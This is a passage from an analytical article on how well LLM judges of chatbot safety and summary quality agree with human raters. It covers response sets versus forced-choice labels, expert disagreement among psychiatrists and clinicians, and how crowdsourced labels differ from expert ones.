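The 31% is therefore the worst result under an assumption about people that the experiment did not test. For toxicity, the researchers also picked comments that had divided the original raters, so the problem would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample. The other ten tasks covered summaries, chat replies and whether one sentence follows from another. None covered suicide risk, law or politics, so I wouldn't assume the same number applies there.

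Rankings don't always differ. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the same judge ranked first on Cohen's kappa and on a direct test of how well each judge estimated prevalence. But on the page that accompanies their code, Guerdan and colleagues show a case in which the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth on forced-choice agreement. When the models judged fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries people would call fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Because this calculation assumed that people were never undecided, the models' own leanings were enough to cause the mistake.

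### Blocking replies and counting harm

The study scored judges on two tasks. In content filtering, a judge decides which replies to block and is scored on how often its decisions match people's. In prevalence estimation, a judge estimates how common harm is and is scored on the gap between its estimate and the human one. Both tasks need a threshold, τ, the share of response sets that must include "harmful" before a reply counts as harmful.

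Suppose a developer tests 1,000 replies. For 100 of them, everyone finds only "harmful" reasonable, and for 700, everyone finds only "not harmful" reasonable. The other 200 divide raters as in the table. By majority vote, the people call 100 replies harmful and the judge calls 300 harmful. The developer would conclude that the judge overstates the rate of harm threefold and makes 200 wrong filtering decisions. With response sets, both the people and the judge count 300 replies as harmful at a threshold of 50% and 100 at a threshold of 75%.

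The best judge for filtering replies can differ from the best judge for estimating how many should be blocked. A judge that wrongly blocks 50 replies and wrongly passes 50 others makes 100 filtering mistakes, but its prevalence estimate is still right because the errors cancel out. Developers sometimes correct a judge's prevalence estimate with a sample of human labels, but if the human raters also had to pick one option, the correction shifts the estimate towards the option they tended to pick.

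### When people are sure

Majority labels also hide how certain the raters were. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped items by how much the human raters agreed, then compared the judge with the raters within each group. One test used MNLI, a dataset in which five people per item decided whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement.

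| Human labels | Share of items | Between individual people | Between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge scores higher than a person only on items that divide people, and much lower where people agree. Its score over all the items makes it seem as good as a person, which Elangovan and colleagues call an illusion.

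That comparison is a little unfair to both sides. Human alpha is 1.00 in the unanimous group because the researchers selected those items for unanimity, so any mistake puts the judge below it. In the divided groups, the judge has an advantage because its alpha compares two majorities instead of individual labels. The judge's error rate on the unanimous items is easier to interpret. Claude 3 Sonnet contradicted all five people on 11% of them, and on 20% of the unanimous items in SNLI. For a safety judge, these would be the most worrying mistakes, since they include cases where every clinician recognised a dangerous reply.

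A rater that answers at random can look good on items that divide human raters. Elangovan and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two artificial human raters and a third that answered at random. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any answer must match one of them, so the random rater agrees with them more than they agree with each other. Its weakness became obvious only as the share of items with consistent human labels grew.

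An LLM judge doesn't always agree more with experts when the experts agree with each other. Mistral Large 2 rated the coherence of news summaries that three experts had also rated from 1 to 5. Its agreement with the experts' median, measured by alpha, was 0.55 on the summaries that divided them most, but only 0.35 where all three agreed. This is probably because the experts agreed most at the ends of the scale, which the judge avoided. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of summaries.

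The choice of reference matters more when people disagree. On the summaries that divided the experts most, Mistral's relevance ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts' median, and Claude 3 Sonnet's had 0.36. Against a single expert, the correlations fell to 0.19 for Mistral and 0.22 for Claude, which put Claude ahead. Narayanan points out that this analysis used only the experts' ratings, and that the format of a rating is separate from who gives it. Response sets would not explain why experts and crowdworkers scored the same summaries so differently.

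### Keeping the full distribution

Researchers can avoid majority voting by keeping the whole distribution of labels, such as 43% "harmful" and 57% "not harmful". They then need to measure how far the judge's distribution is from the human one. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, M) = ½ KL(P‖Q) + ½ KL(M‖Q)

P is the human distribution, M is the judge's, and Q is the average of the two. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P(c) × log₂(P(c)/Q(c)) over all options c. It is 0 when P and M are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

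In the worked example, the distributional measure gives a difference of about 0.04, while a majority vote treats the same pair as a complete disagreement. The distributional measure is therefore much fairer to the judge, though it still shows a difference where the views are identical. In tests by Guerdan and colleagues, distributional measures did best among those that used forced choices, and one came close to response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. It is less clear which one to use, because an earlier version of the paper recommends a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence and the code's page recommends Jensen–Shannon.

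Three ratings are too few to give a useful distribution for a single item, so Elangovan and colleagues group items with the same human median, pool all the labels in each group, and compare the pooled distributions. Pooling can hide mistakes. Suppose three people score one reply 2, 3 and 3 and another 3, 3 and 4. The judge scores each reply three times and gives the first 3, 3 and 4 and the second 2, 3 and 3. The judge has ranked the wrong reply higher, but the pooled distributions are identical, so the divergence between them is zero. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend also reporting results separately for items on which people agreed.

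Collecting response sets addresses the problem more directly. With two options, researchers can add a "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both seem reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, so letting raters tick every score they would accept is easier. Guerdan and colleagues then compare the share of people who accept each option with the judge's share, and average the squared differences. In the worked example, the shares are 70% for "harmful" and 60% for "not harmful" for both the raters and the judge, so the error is zero.

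For existing data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting about 100 ratings as both forced choices and response sets to estimate how people pick when undecided. In their experiments this worked almost as well as having every response set, but the paired ratings came from reconstructed response sets, not from real people. It is also unclear how much extra work response sets create. Guerdan and colleagues think they may be quicker than a forced choice on simple questions and slower on forms with many options. They also argue that hasty response sets still rank judges reliably, but under their own proof the ranking can flip if raters' mistakes move the human ratings towards those of the worse judge.

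### The system still has to decide

If many raters tick both boxes, their labels don't settle whether a filter should block a reply, which is an obvious objection to paying for them. Guerdan and colleagues answer that a forced choice only hides the uncertainty, while a threshold lets the developer decide openly how to handle it. A developer worried about suicide risk could block any reply that 30% of clinicians would accept as harmful. A forum that wants to protect political argument might require 80%. With majority voting, the result depends partly on how undecided raters lean, which nobody chose and which may change with the next panel.

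Response sets are a good answer to this problem, but they do lose some information. An undecided clinician who must give one verdict may pick "harmful" because missing a dangerous reply is worse than flagging a harmless one. A response set doesn't record this professional judgement about how serious each kind of error is. Researchers would need to ask about it separately and use the answers to set the threshold for labelling a reply harmful.

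The developer must also decide which label the threshold applies to. In the worked example, more than half the raters accept "harmful" as reasonable, and more than half accept "not harmful". A 50% threshold therefore blocks the reply if applied to "harmful" but allows it if applied to "not harmful".

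## How far experts agree with one another

Any check of an LLM judge against experts depends on how far the experts agree with one another. In a 2026 study of chatbot replies about mental health, three psychiatrists who scored single replies from 1 to 5 agreed poorly. In another study from that year on the same subject, six clinicians agreed fairly well when they rated whole conversations with a detailed checklist.

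### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users and collected replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. Each reply carried one of ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with delusions. The three psychiatrists who rated the replies had different specialties and theoretical leanings. Their 90-minute joint training included practice ratings and a discussion of where they differed. Each then rated all 360 replies alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

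| Factor | ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
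| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The intraclass correlations range from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor on the scale Jafari and colleagues use (anything below 0.40). They used the version of the measure that counts differences in harshness as disagreement, and those differences were large. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%, and their average scores on boundaries were 1.69 points apart.

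Alpha is negative for four factors but clearly below zero only for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high on boundaries, the others systematically scored low, but alpha can be negative without that pattern. Suppose A and B give every reply a 4 and C gives every reply a 2. On each reply, two of the three possible pairs of raters disagree, or 67%. If you pool all the scores and draw pairs at random, only 44% disagree. Alpha is then 1 − 0.67/0.44, or −0.5, although no rater has reversed another's ranking. The real ratings were similar. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4. The negative alpha shows that C applied a different standard, but it is very weak evidence about whether the three would have ranked the replies differently.

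The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study also disagreed more about suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about the other topics. The average distance between each score and the mean of the three scores was 0.602 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. It was lowest, at 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The paper reports that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other topic, but the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher than the figure for suicide.

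The differences between topics are also fairly small. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 5, the measure is 0.44, and if they give a 3, a 4 and a 5, it is 0.67. So even on suicide, the average disagreement was about one point on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed much more about some replies. They disagreed most about a Grok-4 reply on self-harm, where the measure averaged 1.14 across the eight factors, roughly what scores of 2, 4 and 5 would give.

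### Whether the psychiatrists could have agreed

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described three different approaches. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that could not. B cared most about whether the user would keep talking and look for help. C cared about whether the reply suited the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits.

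Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training or discussion would not resolve the disagreement. They note that the psychiatrists had already trained together and warn that longer training might only teach people to conform. They also argue that the psychiatrists could agree only if at least one gave up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that discussion can't uncover a correct answer if none exists.

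The paper's main example of disagreement is Boundaries, and the rubric explains much of it. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. Many replies probably fit neither description, because they recommended professional help and didn't overstep, but included no reminder that they came from an AI. Expert C gave such replies a 2 because C reserved high marks for an explicit reminder. Expert A gave them a 4 because A thought it was enough to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

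A better rubric could have separate items for whether the reply discloses that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both, since they could check the text. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot has to give the reminder, and Jafari and colleagues are probably right that more training wouldn't help with that. But a developer could then answer it openly as a single policy question, instead of having the disagreement repeated across hundreds of scores.

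The harm ratings also fit the theory less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. In their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores for severity and likelihood indicate that C saw the least harm of the three psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues read the scores the opposite way, as a sign that C saw more harm in the replies, and present this as part of C's coherent outlook. C's view could still be coherent, because a reply can be harmless but inadequate. C may instead have read the scale backwards, in which case some of the disagreement was a mistake.

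The study also cannot separate outlook from personal habit. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so we don't know whether another culturally oriented psychiatrist would rate as C did. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we also don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves. They judged isolated replies, and B remarked that raters have to imagine the person receiving the reply and may imagine different people. A longer conversation could reduce that kind of disagreement. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their result an existence proof. It shows that qualified psychiatrists can share a rubric and still apply systematically different standards.

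### Six clinicians and a checklist

The other study, by Bentley and colleagues, validated VERA-MH, an open-source chatbot safety test developed at Spring Health, a mental-health company. Three clinicians rated each of the 90 simulated conversations on the test's five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected possible suicide risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept to appropriate limits for an AI. Alpha was 0.77 across all five dimensions. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases, and pairs of clinicians matched in 83%.

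The clinicians' form had specific items, such as whether the chatbot had given a crisis resource. The most severe problem determined the rating for each dimension, so one serious failure was enough for "High Potential for Harm", even if the rest of the conversation was good. If a clinician saw no sign of suicide risk, the remaining dimensions automatically became "Not Relevant".

Alpha between each LLM judge and the clinicians' majority rating was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matching a majority is easier than matching one person, so a fairer comparison adds GPT-4o to the panel as a fourth rater. The panel's alpha then falls from 0.77 to 0.76, so GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

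High agreement didn't guarantee that a judge would catch dangerous conversations. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha, but it identified only 77% of the clinicians' "High Potential for Harm" ratings, while GPT-5.2 identified 85%. The differences in alpha are within the margin of error, so it would make more sense to choose between these judges by how much harm they miss.

Agreement also depended on which chatbot the judge was grading. GPT-4o's alpha against the clinicians' majority was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, with 30 conversations in each group. GPT-4o may have been biased towards its own replies, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's conversations, and the other judges showed a similar pattern. In practice runs, the clinicians had been less consistent when a chatbot wrote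 long replies that covered many things.

### Why one panel agreed and the other didn't

The VERA-MH rubric already covered some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. A and C disagreed about how to treat a failure to remind the user that they are talking to an AI. The rubric lists this failure as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", so they would have had to treat it the same way if they had used the rubric. The clinicians' agreement shows that they could apply the rubric consistently. They might still have written different rubrics themselves, although Spring Health did consult outside clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts.

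The conversations in the VERA-MH study also varied more. The simulated users ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk, and the clinicians used the whole scale, rating 31% "Best Practice", 34% "Suboptimal" and 24% "High Potential for Harm". The psychiatrists' harm scores bunched near the top, with averages between 3.9 and 4.8. The ICC rises when the items vary more, even if the raters are no better. For example, if differences between raters and random error together have a variance of 0.5, and the replies' true quality has a variance of 0.2, the ICC is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If true quality has a variance of 1.5 instead, the ICC is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75.

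The panels differed too. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists who would bring different perspectives. The VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated agreement. The VERA-MH clinicians also received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. They had more information to judge from, because they read conversations of up to 20 turns instead of a single reply.

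How the studies calculated agreement probably matters less. Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha without the automatic "Not Relevant" ratings, and again with larger penalties for larger disagreements, and got values from 0.76 to 0.81. Their scoring rule may even have made some disagreements look worse. In 28% of the disagreements between clinicians, one clinician's rating was "Best Practice" and the other's was "High Potential for Harm", and a different answer to one item could cause that.

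The more specific items and the wider range of conversations are probably the biggest reasons for the gap in agreement, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A cheap, direct test would be to have the three psychiatrists rate the same 360 replies again with the VERA-MH items. If agreement rose sharply, the original rubric was a large part of the problem. A narrow range of conversations can't explain all the disagreement, because it doesn't produce a 1.69-point difference between two raters' averages.

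### Agreement among doctors and judges

Psychiatrists also often disagree about diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) tested the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which covers dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for major depression.

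Agreement also varied between hospitals. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio. About a quarter of patients at each site had the diagnosis, so rarity, which can lower kappa, doesn't explain the gap.

Some of the disagreement in those trials may have arisen because patients told the two clinicians different things. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (2026) by giving doctors written cases. The 1,038 doctors, who worked in psychiatry in 19 countries, each diagnosed one or two of nine cases in 2025. Alpha was 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Experience made no significant difference.

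That average combines cases on which nearly all the doctors agreed with cases that split them. For one case, 94% diagnosed bipolar disorder. For another, 41% diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia, so two doctors would agree only about a third of the time. The experts who prepared the cases had settled on schizophrenia for the second, so a majority vote among the doctors would have contradicted the reference label. Boberg and colleagues say their reference diagnoses are not a definitive ground truth.

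More structure seems to help with patients too. HealthDay's *diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) describes a review of 46 studies in which people took a standardised diagnostic interview twice. The pooled kappa was 0.69, higher than for most diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials, but the patients and settings differed, so structure may not explain the whole difference. Laura Duncan, the review's senior author, suggests that these interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on personal experience and interpretation. The same may be true of rubrics for chatbots, since raters can check whether a reply contains a hotline number more easily than whether it is warm.

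Legal decisions can vary even more. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) compared judges who had each decided at least 100 asylum cases between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years. In San Francisco, one judge denied 1.3% of claims and another denied 91.6%. If those two had decided the same cases at those rates, they would have reached different outcomes in at least 90% of them. They are the extremes among 50 judges, so most pairs would be much closer. The comparison also depends on the court assigning cases at random, and specialised dockets can make assignment less random. Still, large differences between judges at the same court are hard to explain by differences in their cases alone.

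The three psychiatrists' level of agreement doesn't look unusual. Their overall ICC of 0.27 is close to the kappa of 0.28 for major depression, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. The VERA-MH figure is closer to clinicians' agreement on dementia.

### When the expert answer is wrong

Experts also make mistakes on questions that have a definite answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished physics problems supplied by specialists. They initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Astra had been right in every one of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Checking disagreements this way is sensible, but it would miss an error that Astra and the specialist had both made.

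Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks and sorted apparent failures by whether the model was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or reference answer was faulty. One grading program rejected P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems written by experts, the reviewers repaired 29 questions and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The LLM judge's instructions stayed the same, so the increase came from correcting the questions and reference answers.

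For the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, the reviewers blamed GPT-5.6 Sol in only 4 of 152 cases. They reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, where faulty references and graders are most likely to turn up, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly all the reference answers were bad.

Clinicians rating a reply about suicide can miss a sentence or misread the scale, and physicists can make the same kinds of mistake. Physicists can redo a calculation to find the error, but clinicians often have no calculation to redo, so their errors stay in the reference labels and look just like differences of opinion.

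### What disagreement means for a judge's score

The three psychiatrists' disagreement puts a low ceiling on any judge's correlation with their average score. The reliability of that average was 0.223 on boundaries and 0.556 on active listening. The square roots of these reliabilities give ceilings of about 0.47 and 0.75. The real ceilings are probably somewhat higher, because these reliabilities are reduced by differences in how harshly the psychiatrists score, which don't affect the correlation when every psychiatrist rates every reply. Even so, a judge with a correlation of 0.45 would be doing about as well as possible on boundaries but could improve a lot on active listening.

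Low agreement among experts doesn't make every answer equally good. Most of the doctors who split over the schizophrenia case chose one of two diagnoses from a list of 30 disorders, so a judge that picked any other would usually disagree with both groups. The psychiatrists disagreed about reminders and warmth, but a reply that told a suicidal person what dose would be lethal would be unacceptable under all three of their outlooks. In the VERA-MH study, all three clinicians agreed on three-quarters of the ratings. If all three independently found serious harm in a conversation and a judge calls it safe, the judge has probably made a mistake, even though the clinicians disagreed about other conversations.

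## How crowdsourced labels compare with expert labels

Few datasets allow a direct comparison of crowd labels with expert labels, because both groups must rate the same items and the researchers must publish each group's ratings separately. One that does is *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the collection discussed earlier of 1,600 summaries that 16 automatic systems produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article's facts, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had covered it in an undergraduate thesis. The crowd workers each had at least 10,000 approved tasks on the platform.

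In November 2026, Narayanan found that the gap described for coherence also appears for the other three qualities. The table gives the correlations, with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge.

| | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
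| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would have rejected this judge based on the crowd labels but would probably have kept it based on the expert labels.

A better judge would not have closed the gap. Narayanan tested six Qwen2.5 models, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, but the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' average score predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did.

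More crowdworkers would barely have helped either. The five workers' average coherence score was already so reliable that averaging an unlimited number of similar workers would raise its correlation with the experts' scores only from 0.040 to about 0.044.

### What the crowd was measuring

Narayanan also found that the system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average scores, depending on the quality they were rating. For the crowd, it accounted for about 1%, which is what chance would produce with 16 systems. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, but chance alone would give about 6% with 100 articles, so the article explains only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed on.

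It is not clear what explains the rest. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that each worker's overall impression influenced all four scores. One summary, for example, ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for factual consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. But if the crowd had simply been scoring overall quality, its overall scores should have followed the experts', and Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two. Summary length didn't explain the crowd's scores either.

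The same pattern could appear if someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the same article. The workers would still agree with one another, and their scores would still depend slightly on the article, but the scores would no longer be related to which system wrote the summary or to the experts' scores. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement figures within each panel, but this mistake would not change those figures. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, and the crowd did give the "camera" summary a lower fluency score than two better-written summaries of the same article. Asking new crowdworkers to rate a few dozen of the summaries would be a cheap way to check.

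If the data are sound, the two panels measured different things, and the experts' scores are probably the better measure of quality because they put stronger models such as BART and Pegasus near the top. However, the crowdworkers rated once and alone, while the experts had a second round that raised their agreement. Before that round, the experts' alpha was lower than the crowd's 0.49. With the same chance to reconsider, the crowd might have moved closer to the experts.

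*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that two other judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed with the experts much more than the crowd did on every quality except fluency. It used the same SummEval ratings, so it extends the finding to more judges but not to another crowd. Gemma 3's alpha with the experts on fluency was −0.38, which overstates their disagreement. The alpha was so low largely because the experts' median was 5 for 86% of summaries and Gemma 3 scored more harshly. Its unrounded scores still had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' scores, at 0.25.

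### Professional translators and the crowd

Crowd and expert labels had already diverged in machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Crowdworkers had scored Chinese-to-English translations, eight by machine systems and one by humans, by comparing them with a separate human reference translation. They ranked the human translation last. Freitag and colleagues then had professional translators mark every error in the same texts, with serious errors usually counting five times as much as minor ones. The professionals ranked the human translation first.

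Part of this difference could come from the method, since raters who mark errors have to justify a low score. Freitag and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers and professionals use the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals gave the two human translations 4.34 and 4.29, and the best machine system 4.03. The crowd's averages all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and ranked one of the human translations seventh of ten. Each passage got three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd, but this probably has little effect on averages over 2,000 passages per system.

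The crowd did better on translations from English into German, where it ranked two human translations first and second. It ranked a third human translation, which linguists had deliberately reworded to be less literal, fifth, behind two machine systems. The professionals ranked that translation third, behind the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, a crowd may also mark down a good chatbot reply that takes an unfamiliar approach. Translation and summarisation can't show how large that effect would be for replies about suicide or law, because they are not usually contested or high-stakes and a trained reader can often point to the mistake.

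Freitag and colleagues also found that most automatic scoring programs matched the professionals' rankings better than the competition's crowdsourced scores did. These programs predate today's LLM judges.

### When the rater has no settled opinion

A crowdworker may have no settled opinion on a question of value. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the ratings that developers use to train chatbots reflect real preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

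Other people form an opinion while they answer, using whatever the question brings to mind. Their answers can be sincere and still change with the wording. For example, people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

A third problem is that raters may understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. Each could score a reply the same way every time, so asking them to rate it again wouldn't reveal the problem. Researchers would have to ask the raters how they understood the word, or test whether different groups use it differently.

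Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' replies, they found 44 cases in which someone scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem balanced or evasive depending on the rater's mood.

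The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as answers with no opinion behind them and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. These counts depend heavily on how they defined the categories. They generally took a large swing on a trivial exchange to mean there was no opinion, and a swing on a controversial one to mean the opinion was formed on the spot. The greeting involves no difficult values, so it may only show careless scoring.

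The other dataset is closer to safety work. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people from the online platform Prolific rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. A language model wrote the requests at different levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. The same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons, and by 16 to 30 points in another 13%. (The paper's higher figure of 36% includes four pairs in which one request was meant to be more harmful than the other, so different scores were often correct.)

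Both requests in one of the equivalent pairs were for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety controls. One person gave the first version 100 and the second 0. The average scores were 80 and 65, so the wording affected many raters. But the second version mentions maximising power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some raters may have noticed a difference that the researcher thought unimportant.

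Neither dataset includes a panel of experts, so these results don't show that experts would be steadier. An expert who has never thought about how a chatbot should answer a particular message may also form an opinion on the spot. Repeating a few items for every rater would measure how steady each group is. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

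### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing raters who contradict themselves from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points, but both figures seem to overstate the effect.

To get the first figure, the researchers repeatedly drew a panel of five raters for each request and called the request harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The headline figure is probably the total of 28 reversals, or about 18.7%. Dropping the less consistent raters would then change 17 verdicts, or 11%.

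The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average lies midway between them, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

How the researchers measured consistency matters even more. They didn't use repeated or matching requests here. Instead, they grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated this ratio for each rater and theme:

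inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same rater's scores in random groups of the same size

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take that as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at different levels of harm, so a careful rater should often give different scores within a theme.

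Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a student's question about prevention to a request for dangerous instructions. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. Another thinks a chatbot should avoid the subject and scores them 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90, a variance of 14. If random groups of each rater's scores have a variance of 800, the ratio of the first variance to the second is 1 for the first rater and about 0.02 for the other. The measure would flag the first rater, even though that rater separated the requests by how dangerous they were, and keep the second, who reacted mainly to the topic.

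This may help explain why the less consistent raters were also more permissive. Across raters, the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. You would also expect this correlation if some strict raters marked whole topics as harmful while more permissive raters judged each request separately.

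Filtering with this measure could therefore remove legitimate views. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't remove most of any one group, such as women or conservatives. But the remaining raters would be stricter as a group. A developer might want that for suicide risk, but should then openly choose a stricter threshold instead of presenting the filter as quality control. Dropping people who give very different scores to an identical item is easier to defend, as long as they rated enough repeated items to rule out a single slip. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve models trained on these ratings.

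### Where lay groups match professionals

Crowds do much better at judging whether news is accurate. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers each research the same 207 articles, which Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk, who each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headlines and opening lines. They then averaged ratings from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

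The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and all three chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49% of articles. When laypeople could see who had published each article, the average rating of eight laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than the correlation among fact-checkers. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66.

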